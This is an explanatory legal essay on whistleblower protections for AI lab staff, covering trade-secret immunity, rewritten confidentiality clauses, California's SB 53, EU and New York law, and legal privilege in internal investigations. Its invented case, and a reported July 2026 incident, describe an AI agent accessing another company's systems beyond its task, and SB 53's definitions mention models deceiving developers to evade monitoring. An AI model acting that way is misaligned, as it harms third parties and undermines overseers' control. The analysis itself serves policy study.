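An employee who may lawfully report can still fear a lawsuit for what she discloses. An agent's transcript may reveal how the developer trains or instructs its models, and the developer may call that a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives her some protection. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

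Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer there to a policy that does. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees if it later sues the employee under the Act, but it loses nothing if it doesn't plan to sue.

The immunity does not cover telling a journalist a trade secret or posting it online. It covers disclosure to an outside assessor such as METR only if the information goes through the assessor to a lawyer or official. It probably doesn't cover a report to a regulator in Brussels, because the officials must be federal, state or local. The immunity removes liability only under trade-secret law, so it does not itself stop the developer from dismissing the engineer, and it would not excuse her for breaking into a colleague's account to get the transcript.

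She also has to suspect a violation of law. The agent read files on another company's server without permission, which might be a crime, so she could give the transcript to a prosecutor in confidence. If her only objection is that the model is too dangerous to release in six weeks, she has to suspect that the release would break a law.

Much of what she knows may not be a trade secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the open letter, limits intellectual property and trade secrets to information about how systems work that would help another organisation copy them and remove the company's competitive advantage. He treats confidential information as a wider category, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no such advantage. A message in which the manager lets the test continue after an alert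 would be confidential only in this wider sense. The developer could try to enforce an ordinary confidentiality contract over that message, and immunity from trade-secret law would not obviously protect her against a claim for breach of contract. The contract therefore needs its own carve-out, a clause stating which disclosures the duty of confidentiality does not cover.

### A silence clause rewritten

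Suppose the lawyers in the invented case decide that "keep this confidential" is too vague and ask the three witnesses to sign this:

> To protect the integrity of the investigation, I will not discuss the incident or my interview with anyone without written approval from the legal department. If a government agency contacts me, I will inform the legal department immediately. All information about the incident is a company trade secret. Any breach may lead to dismissal. Nothing here affects rights that I cannot waive by law.

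It is more precise than the original instruction, and worse.

| Words | Why they fail |
|---|---|
| "with anyone" | This includes the SEC, every other agency and the witness's own lawyer. |
| "without written approval" | The company's lawyers decide who may report, as under KBR's old form. |
| "the incident" | The ban extends to the event itself, including matters that labour law may let colleagues discuss. |
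| "inform the legal department" | The company learns who is talking to an agency. KBR's corrected form requires no such notice. |
| "All information ... is a company trade secret" | This is untrue of much of it, and the notice of immunity is missing. |
| "rights that I cannot waive by law" | A witness would need a lawyer to work out which rights these are, and she has just promised not to talk to one. |

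The clause also has no end date. The threat of dismissal would be less of a problem in a narrow clause, but here it gives every overbroad word its force. A better version could read:

> I may report a possible violation of law, or a danger to the public, to any government agency at any time. I may answer its questions, give it records I have permission to see, and keep any award it pays me. I do not need the company's approval and do not have to tell the company before or afterwards. I may also talk to my own lawyer. I am not liable under trade-secret law if I disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same applies if I disclose it in a document I file under seal in a lawsuit. Until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, I will not compare recollections of the weekend with the other two witnesses,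 because the investigators have not yet recorded all three first accounts. I may still discuss pay, working conditions and discipline with them.

The permission to report dangers goes further than Rule 21F-17 or the trade-secret immunity. A developer can grant it by contract, and would then struggle to argue that a report it had allowed in writing was trade-secret theft. Because of the limit on records, the permission does not cover searching through other people's files. The ban on comparing recollections still restricts discussion of the underlying event, so the developer has to rely on its stated reason and the two-day limit to justify the ban under labour law.

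The new text in the interview form does not let the engineer talk to METR or a newspaper. Her employment contract still governs those conversations, and if it contains the old ban on speaking to "anyone", the developer has to correct the contract too.

### Whether a carve-out changes what people do

Employees sign long agreements on their first day and rarely read them closely, so a clause that permits reports to regulators may not persuade a frightened engineer to make one. She will remember the threat of dismissal because the investigator presented it to her directly, but she would have to search the agreement to find the permission.

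The SEC's settlement with KBR gives the sceptic some support. Besides correcting its form, KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the old one since August 2011, send them the order, and tell them that they did not need the general counsel's permission to go to the authorities. A new form would not have helped people who remembered only the old one. OpenAI likewise wrote to its former employees in 2024, in addition to changing its exit papers.

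Neither the KBR order nor the Foot Locker order contains evidence of how much wording affects behaviour. In both cases the SEC found no one who had been silenced, but that could be because the terms silenced people effectively or because nobody had read them. The cases therefore don't show that a carve-out produces more reports.

A carve-out for reports to authorities can help an employee who has never read it. If she consults a lawyer, the lawyer can read it and tell her that the contract does not prevent her from reporting. The carve-out also makes it harder for the security team to claim that a report to an agency breached confidentiality. It helps less if she never consults a lawyer, which is the case the sceptic has in mind.

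For her, the delivery matters more than the legal drafting. The rewritten clause puts the permission before the restriction and fits on one page, so the investigator can read it aloud before the interview and leave the witness a copy. After the interviews, a developer can check whether witnesses understood by asking them in an anonymous survey whether they may contact the state's attorney general about the incident without telling the company. If many answer "no" or "don't know", the investigators need to explain the clause better, even if its text is sound.

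## Which AI safety disclosures the law protects

The rewritten clause lets the engineer in the invented case report a danger to any government agency, but only because the developer agreed to it. Without such a clause, she has to rely on the law, which gives her less protection. A *protected disclosure* is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. To qualify, her disclosure has to meet four conditions, which concern who she is, what she discloses, who receives it, and how good her grounds are for believing it. A safety researcher who reports a real danger to a newspaper is usually not protected, because the newspaper is the wrong recipient. A contractor who reports the same danger to the attorney general may not be protected either, because he is not an employee.

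These conditions also limit confidentiality rules. In California, a developer may not adopt a rule that prevents a protected disclosure, so an instruction to discuss an investigation with nobody can be unlawful even if nobody has obeyed it. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 works in much the same way.

### SB 53: reporting a danger when nobody has broken a law

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, a central complaint of the June 2024 open letter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, partly addresses that complaint. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds duties for large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

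An employee may not know whether her employer has crossed the computing threshold. On 26 January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, also named Google and Anthropic among the companies subject to Californian and EU rules. Both may be right, because a developer can cross the threshold without publishing how much computing power it used.

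SB 53 gives its special protection to *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that leads to death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
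- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The engineer reviews network records, so whether she is covered may depend on how broadly the law is read. LawAI notes that a broad reading covers everyone who works on information security, because they help to prevent unauthorised access to the weights, while a narrow reading covers only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording favours the broad reading but expects a court may have to decide. A frontier developer must inform covered employees of their rights, either with workplace notices or with a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges. The engineer can't infer her own status from a workplace notice, but a personal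 notice may be a clue that she is covered, and if she has acknowledged one, the developer will find it awkward to argue later that she never was.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

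In the invented case, the agent read some files and hurt nobody, but the definition covers harm that could happen. The engineer would have to explain how the released model might, for example, break into a hospital network on its own and injure more than 50 patients. The transcript helps her somewhat, because the agent noted that the server was outside its task and continued anyway. Her case would be much weaker if a user had told the agent to continue because, as LawAI points out, the definition excludes attacks directed by a human, however large.

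An employee who reports a danger needs only "reasonable cause to believe" it exists, so the law can protect her even if she turns out to be wrong. Her belief would be harder to defend if she had seen fifty transcripts in which agents found the same open firewall and did not go through it. But the developer can hardly fault her for ignoring transcripts it kept from her. A developer that wants fewer mistaken reports to the state therefore has a reason to show its staff more of the evidence.

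SB 53 protects disclosures to four recipients: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The head of safety almost certainly qualifies. The researcher who set up the test is a doubtful case, because he can probably correct the firewall but not delay the release. LawAI notes that the statute does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress.

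A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule or contract that prevents these disclosures. An instruction to "keep this confidential" violates SB 53 if it stops the engineer from writing to the attorney general or the head of safety. A two-day ban on comparing recollections with the researcher probably doesn't, as long as the engineer can still report the danger to everyone on the list.

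SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, with two duties that OpenAI's published policy does not promise for safety concerns. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in the report. With six weeks until the release, the engineer would get a monthly update in time to take the concern elsewhere, but the quarterly summary might reach the board too late.

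LawAI noticed a weakness in the channel. A covered employee needs only "good faith" to use it, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported fear has used the channel properly, yet may have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and fires her. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

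### California's older protections

Employees outside the covered group depend on the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024). It protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. They may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to an employee who can investigate or correct the violation, and they may testify before a public body conducting an inquiry. Internal complaints can concern ordinary matters. *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, a California Supreme Court opinion by Liu, involved a nightclub employee who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The section applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, which is important for safety staff.

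SB 53 made this older law more useful by creating new violations to report. A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the invented developer promises in its framework that staff will stop a test at the first alert. The manager's decision to continue then breaks the law, and any employee can report it to any government agency without having to predict 50 deaths. If the developer made that promise only in an internal handbook, breaking it does not violate SB 53. The engineer's protection therefore depends partly on what her employer promised in public, and a developer can reduce that protection by publishing a vaguer framework.

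She could also report the intrusion itself, since reading another company's files without permission may be a crime. That would bring the matter to a prosecutor, but it would not oblige anyone to consider whether the model is safe to release.

Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it *believes* she disclosed something or may do so. This helps employees who are wrongly suspected, whose position was uncertain under OpenAI's definition of retaliation. SB 53's own section has no such wording. It doesn't mention relatives either, which LawAI criticises because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 does forbid punishing an employee for a family member's report, so the gap LawAI describes concerns reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

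Section 1102.5, the older law, does not apply to an employer's rules protecting trade secrets or lawyer-client privilege, or to action against employees who break those rules. SB 53's section has no such exception. If two employees give the attorney general the same transcript, and it reveals how the developer trains its models, the covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk appears to be better protected than the uncovered employee who reports a crime. The federal immunity for trade secrets would shield the uncovered employee from liability under trade-secret law, but it would shield the covered employee only if she also suspects a violation of law. It protects neither of them from dismissal. The uncovered employee would be safer describing what the agent did and letting the attorney general demand the transcript.

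The California Labor Code's *Section 232.5* (2023) forbids employers to require employees to keep quiet about working conditions, make them sign away their right to discuss those conditions, or punish them for speaking. It doesn't limit whom employees may tell, so they may speak to a journalist, and its wording does not exclude supervisors from this protection. But it does not permit employees to disclose proprietary information, trade secrets or legally privileged material. The engineer could probably tell a reporter that too few people cover weekend alerts, but the agent's transcript would almost certainly count as proprietary.

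### Proving retaliation in California

An employer that dismisses a whistleblower will usually give another reason, which may be genuine. SB 53 deals with this by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose the developer dismisses the engineer three weeks after her message to the head of safety, saying that she copied a transcript to her own laptop. She does not have to prove that this reason was a pretext. The developer could defend itself by showing that it had dismissed other people for doing the same.

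Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, mention a dismissal whose motive is disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if her account is right, SB 53's burden of proof might not have helped her. The law counts harm to children as a catastrophic risk only if it meets the same conditions as any other harm, including the threshold of 50 people in one incident. To be protected, she would probably have needed to report a violation of law.

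An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider the deterrent effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an engineer with six weeks, this is more useful than damages several years later. The order could protect her job, but it probably wouldn't delay the release.

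The financial penalty under Section 1102.5 is small, at up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. LawAI contrasts this with the maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53, but adds that a lawsuit for damages could deter companies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes this deterrent as less certain, because SB 53 does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and leaves unclear what a plaintiff can recover. The statute does allow lawyers' fees and preserves remedies under other state laws, which supports LawAI's view. Still, an employee would want to know what she could recover before risking her career to make a report.

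### The European Union

The EU's general whistleblower law, the 2019 Directive, has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, the date Kodama and Chen gave in January. They describe this protection as enforceable for employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so the engineer would need to work at, say, the developer's Dublin office. The Act's safety rules apply to models available in the EU above a threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's.

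The Directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and it must concern a breach of EU law, not merely a danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an engineer who thinks a release is reckless can often argue that the developer has neglected this duty.

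She may report through the company's internal channel or go straight to a competent authority. The European AI Office, which oversees these models, has an online tool for such reports. The law protects her if she goes public, but only under narrow conditions. She is protected if she has already reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. She is also protected if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if she reasonably believes that the authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

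The engineer's three-month period would end well after the release. She could speak to a journalist earlier only if she could defend her belief that there was an imminent danger or that the authority was unable to act. One ambiguous transcript is weak support for either belief, though a pattern across many transcripts might be enough.

The EU's Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act, goes somewhat further in two ways. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks, if that person acquired it through work for the signatory and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise seems to cover outside assessors, and it applies even if no law was broken. However, a dismissed employee probably could not enforce it herself.

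### New York removed its protection

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, aligned most of the Act with California's SB 53 but dropped these protections, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

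The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no section on employees and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. It requires the state to provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. An engineer could use it, but the Act does not stop her employer from dismissing her for doing so.

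The Act gives engineers in New York no special AI whistleblower protection, but it leaves their existing rights intact. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of dangers to public health or safety even when no law is broken, and significant harm to a single person can be enough. An engineer in New York could therefore have wider protection than an employee covered by California's AI provision.

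### The proposed federal law

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let outsiders steal or acquire AI technology. A violation can be a breach of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety.

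That last part would let the engineer report that the developer had ignored her transcript. She wouldn't have to show that a law had been broken or estimate the number of deaths. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary for the public, she could go to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back with double back pay.

The bill has support from both parties and outside groups. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, announced a letter from 22 organisations to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, and argued that non-disclosure and severance agreements discourage AI workers from approaching the government, including Congress. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if one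 senator objects. It did not pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. There is no known vote since, so the bill was not yet law as of December 2026. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the proposals before passing them, but waiting for a better bill is also risky. Cooley noted in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode SB 53 without passing whistleblower protections of its own, employees who report a lawful but dangerous release could lose the protection they have now.

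### Whether SB 53 protects too few people

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and links the narrower final version to companies' wish to avoid bad publicity and protect their trade secrets. LawAI also objects to leaving out contractors, because developers use them to test models by attacking them and to evaluate the models' safety. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and by different routes might not either, because the harm has to come from a single incident. An employee may decide not to report if she has to predict the size of a disaster to know whether the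 law protects her.

The concern about trade secrets is legitimate, but it is mainly about who receives a report. The law could let contractors report to the attorney general without letting them disclose anything to competitors. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and tells officials to strongly consider trade secrets before sharing the reports with other parts of government. More reports would still mean more copies of confidential information in government files, and LawAI notes that the law does not require the attorney general to keep the identities of people who report confidential. Better protection of the files would address this and help whistleblowers too.

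A company could also reply that wider protection would overwhelm the people who read the reports. LawAI partly supports this by acknowledging that staff responsible for safety incidents are well placed to judge risks and likely to send better-informed reports. Suppose covered employees send an agency 10 reports a year, 5 of them sound, and wider protection adds 40 more, 8 of them sound. Now 13 of the 50 reports are sound. If the agency can investigate them all, it finds 8 more real problems than before. If it can investigate only 20 and picks them at random, it finds about 5 real problems, the same as before.

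On these invented numbers, whether wider protection helps depends on the agency's capacity and how well it sorts reports. LawAI urges California to build expertise in the attorney general's office and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene when nobody has broken a law, so even a well-staffed office may not be able to do much in those cases. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish yearly anonymised figures on covered employees' reports, which should give a first idea of whether the channel gets too many reports or too few.

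### The engineer and five recipients

The engineer wants to say that the agent knowingly left its task and that the developer should not release the model in six weeks. In the table, we assume that she is a covered employee under SB 53 and has reasonable grounds for what she reports. For section 1102.5 and the EU Directive, we also assume that she can identify a breach of law. We assume that the law in each row applies to her, so for the EU Directive she works in Dublin.

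| Law | Manager | Colleague | Regulator | Outside assessor | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Only a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| Section 1102.5 | Yes, except trade secrets | Only one who can investigate or correct the violation | Any government agency, except trade secrets | No | No |
| Section 232.5 | Working conditions only | Working conditions only | Working conditions only | Working conditions only | Working conditions only |
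| EU Directive | Yes, most safely through the internal channel | Only one who handles reports | Yes | No | Only under the conditions for going public |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Yes | Unclear | Congress or the Justice Department | No | No |

In California, the law protects the engineer if she tells the manager who let the test continue, but he has the most reason to want the matter dropped. She would do better to write to the head of safety, who also has authority over it.

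As the colleague column shows, these laws leave room for the silence rules that developers most often want. None of them clearly lets her discuss the transcript with a researcher who has no power to act on it, although he may be the person best able to tell her if she has misread it. Federal labour law may protect parts of that conversation, such as any discussion of whether the company is about to blame them both for the firewall.

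The engineer has no protection for sending the transcript to an outside assessor, apart from what she says about working conditions, even though the assessor may understand it better than any official. The assessor's staff also lack protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation, so a developer could end an assessor's access after an unwelcome report to the state. Developers can fill part of the gap by allowing disclosures to assessors, as Anthropic did when it told employees to share most kinds of information with METR. An employee who relies on such permission should keep a copy, because the company can withdraw it and she may later have to show that it was in force when she spoke.

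## Investigations run by lawyers under legal privilege

A developer can keep most of an investigation secret without a silence rule by putting its lawyers in charge. Suppose the general counsel in the invented case takes over the inquiry on Tuesday and tells the investigators that they now work for her. From then on, *legal privilege*, the right to withhold from courts and opponents any communications made to obtain legal advice, covers most of what witnesses tell the investigators and what the investigators write to the lawyers. Nobody has to state why this investigation needs secrecy. This works much like a categorical rule with no end date, except that the company can decide after the event which investigations to include.

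Privilege lets the company refuse to hand material over, but it does not forbid the engineer to talk. The company can lose that right by sharing the material too widely, so its lawyers have a reason to ask witnesses to stay silent and to keep findings from colleagues who could use them. Some whistleblower protections, including California's section 1102.5 and Rule 21F-17, also have exceptions for privileged information. The engineer may therefore be protected when she tells an agency what the agent did, but not when she repeats what the company's lawyer said about it.

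### Communications and facts

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. Upjohn told the managers to treat the inquiry as "highly confidential", though they could discuss it with colleagues who might help them answer. The company voluntarily reported some of the payments to the SEC and sent a copy of the report to the tax authority, which then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

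An appeals court had limited the privilege to the "control group", the senior people who act on the lawyers' advice, because it feared that a wider privilege would create a "zone of silence" in companies. The Supreme Court rejected this limit because lawyers often need information that only junior employees have. In the invented case, the lawyers could not advise the developer without hearing from the engineer who read the network records.

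The Court responded to the concern that privilege would hide information by explaining that it protects communications but not the underlying facts. An opponent can make an engineer testify about what she saw, but not about what she told the company's lawyer.

| Material in the invented case | Can the developer withhold it as privileged? |
|---|---|
| The agent's transcript and the network records | No, even if it sends copies to its lawyers |
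| What the engineer saw | No |
| What she told the company's lawyers | Yes |
| The lawyers' interview notes | Almost always |
| A report by the developer's regular security contractor | Doubtful |

According to the Court, this leaves the opponent no worse off than if the employees had never spoken to the lawyers. That was fairly convincing in Upjohn's case, because the company had given the tax authority a list of the people it interviewed, and the authority had already questioned about 25 of them. An outsider investigating an AI developer may not know whom to ask. Some facts also exist only because of the investigation. If the lawyers have researchers run the agent 200 more times to see how often it goes through an open firewall, the developer will probably claim protection for the results, and nobody without access to the model can repeat the test.

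### The warning before an interview

Company lawyers now commonly begin interviews with an *Upjohn warning*, named after the case, although the Court didn't prescribe one. The lawyer explains that she represents the company and not the employee, that their conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the company alone. The company can waive it and give the employee's words to a prosecutor without asking him. The lawyer usually also asks him to keep the conversation confidential.

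The first part of the warning is honest and useful, because a frightened researcher may otherwise assume that a friendly lawyer represents him. The request for confidentiality can cause the same trouble as "keep this confidential". An employee with no legal training will not work out that he may repeat the facts but not the conversation, so the lawyer needs to tell him this, and also that he may report to the authorities.

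### One of the significant purposes

A company often has reasons to investigate besides getting legal advice. The D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014) made it easy to claim privilege in such cases. Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, alleged in a lawsuit that KBR and its subcontractors had inflated costs and taken kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq. When he asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation, the trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that federal regulations and company policy had required the investigation, so KBR would have carried it out even without wanting legal advice.

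The appeals court reversed the order. It held that, for privilege to apply, obtaining or giving legal advice need only be "one of the significant purposes" of an internal investigation, even if a regulation requires the company to investigate. It didn't matter that non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews, because they were directed by KBR's law department. Nor did it matter that nobody had told the witnesses that the purpose was legal advice. The court also noted that KBR had told employees not to discuss their interviews without the general counsel's permission. The SEC penalised KBR for a similar restriction the following year.

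Under this test, a developer doesn't lose the privilege just because SB 53 requires it to report an incident. Almost any serious AI incident raises a legal question, such as whether the developer owes the other company damages, so a general counsel who wants privilege can usually find a significant legal purpose. The test does not cover work that engineers do for their own reasons before any lawyer is involved, and the ruling binds only federal courts in Washington, D.C. In a second decision in the same case, according to Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege Again* (2015), the court made it much harder to argue that a company waives privilege by mentioning its investigation in a lawsuit. A developer may therefore be able to tell a judge that it investigated without disclosing what it found.

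### Why Capital One had to hand over its report

In 2020, Capital One, a US bank, failed to shield a technical report from disclosure. The report concerned a 2019 intrusion that exposed the data of 106 million applicants, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020). The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate such incidents. After the breach, it hired a law firm and signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work at the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them.

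After the breach at Capital One, customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report on it. *In re Capital One* (Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) concerned *work-product protection*, which is a companion to legal privilege and covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. The company had to show that litigation was a real likelihood and that the report would not have existed in essentially the same form without it. Capital One met the first condition but not the second. The descriptions of Mandiant's services before and after the breach were identical, and the bank had at first paid from a retainer it classed as "business critical". The report had also gone to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and an outside auditor, which the judge took as evidence that Capital One needed it for business reasons. He ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs under a protective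 order, which did not require making it public.

KBR and Capital One got different results mainly because the courts applied different tests. KBR had to show only that legal advice was one significant purpose of its inquiry, while Capital One had to show that its report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. A developer with a standing incident team is in much the same position as Capital One, because the team would analyse the transcripts whether or not anyone sued.

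The judge was right on the facts, but treating wide circulation as evidence of a business purpose discourages companies from sharing a report with everyone it could help, because sharing makes the report harder to protect. Capital One complained that companies would stop keeping investigators on retainer or would hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The judge replied that they could use different contractors, work descriptions or teams.

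### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, examined what lawyers do in practice. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators (who reconstruct how an intruder got in), insurers, regulators and others, but not with companies' own general counsels. They did not record the interviews because early participants were uncomfortable with it. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview, and they sent participants a summary of the findings to check. The researchers acknowledge that such interviews can show how a practice works but not exactly how common it is or what it causes.

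None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers attributed the decline in written reports to Capital One. One said he used to get them about 75% of the time and now got them about 25% of the time or less. Some were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so reports are least likely for the incidents that others could learn the most from.

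Lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One described investigators who suggested nine repairs and were asked to leave them out of the report. If the client adopted only three and one of the others would have prevented the next breach, a plaintiff could use the list to prove negligence. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough. The investigators objected that staff leave, that 7,000 network addresses are too many to read out over the phone, and that a security team without a written recommendation finds it harder to get money from management. Lawyers who passed on the advice themselves often got it wrong.

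The restrictions also affected the investigation. Some lawyers joined every substantive conversation between the investigators and the client. Employees who knew the systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered the questions put to them. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence might be gone by the time a request had passed through the lawyers.

The investigators sell reports and follow-up work, so they have an interest in saying that companies need more of both. But the lawyers described the same practices, and some shared the concern, so the evidence that lawyers suppress written findings is good. The evidence that this leads to more breaches is weaker, because nobody compared later breaches at companies with and without reports.

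The lawyers' caution may also cost their clients more than it saves. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few of the lawsuits reach the stage at which opponents can demand documents. Suppose, using invented figures, that opponents obtain a full report after 4% of incidents, and that it then costs the company an extra $5 million. The expected cost is $200,000 per incident. If the same report cuts the chance of a $20 million repeat by two percentage points, the expected saving is $400,000. A lawyer who is responsible only for litigation will consider the cost but not the saving.

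### How far this applies to AI incidents

No comparable study of AI developers exists, so any conclusion about them is an inference from cybersecurity. AI developers have at least as strong a motive to keep investigations privileged as companies that suffer data breaches. Those companies are usually victims of a crime, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into someone else's systems. A written finding that staff had ignored a warning would help anyone suing the developer.

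A developer also has more reason to put its findings in writing. A bank can repair its firewall without understanding the intruder, but a developer that doesn't find out why its agents attacked another company may train the next model to do the same. Its own researchers need the answer, and they can't work from an account given over the phone. OpenAI published a technical report within six weeks of the attack and let METR publish another, though most of the lawyers in the study would have handled a breach differently.

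The practice of keeping findings out of writing is most likely to carry over to findings about what people did. OpenAI left the review of its response processes out of its technical report, but there is no evidence that lawyers were behind this, and a company could reasonably do the same for other reasons. But if a developer's lawyers wanted to keep one part of an incident out of writing, it would probably be who saw the alert and let the test continue.

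One finding suggests that developers don't need privilege for routine safety tests. Security assessments done before a breach are rarely privileged, and most interviewees thought companies did them anyway, although some lawyers toned down the results. Developers have a similarly strong reason to want the results of tests they run before releasing a model.

### Whether privilege produces candour and investigations

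In *Upjohn*, the US Supreme Court defended privilege on the grounds that people tell lawyers more when the conversation is confidential, and that companies investigate more thoroughly when opponents can't obtain the results. The Court treated both claims as evident and cited no measurements.

The first premise is plausible for a person who hires her own lawyer but much weaker for an employee, because the company holds the privilege. The manager in the invented case fears losing his job more than he fears a lawsuit against the developer. The company's lawyers can pass his statement to the personnel department, and he will know this if they warn him properly. Aviation's protection of statements addresses his fear more directly by limiting how others may use them against him. Privilege may still make an engineer more willing to write "our monitoring was inadequate" if she trusts the company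 and worries only about outsiders.

Even then, she has to believe that the protection will hold. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they avoided criticising a client's security in writing in case a court later released their emails. A defender of privilege can fairly answer that the problem here is uncertain privilege, which the Supreme Court called "little better than no privilege at all", and that the remedy for unwritten reports is stronger protection.

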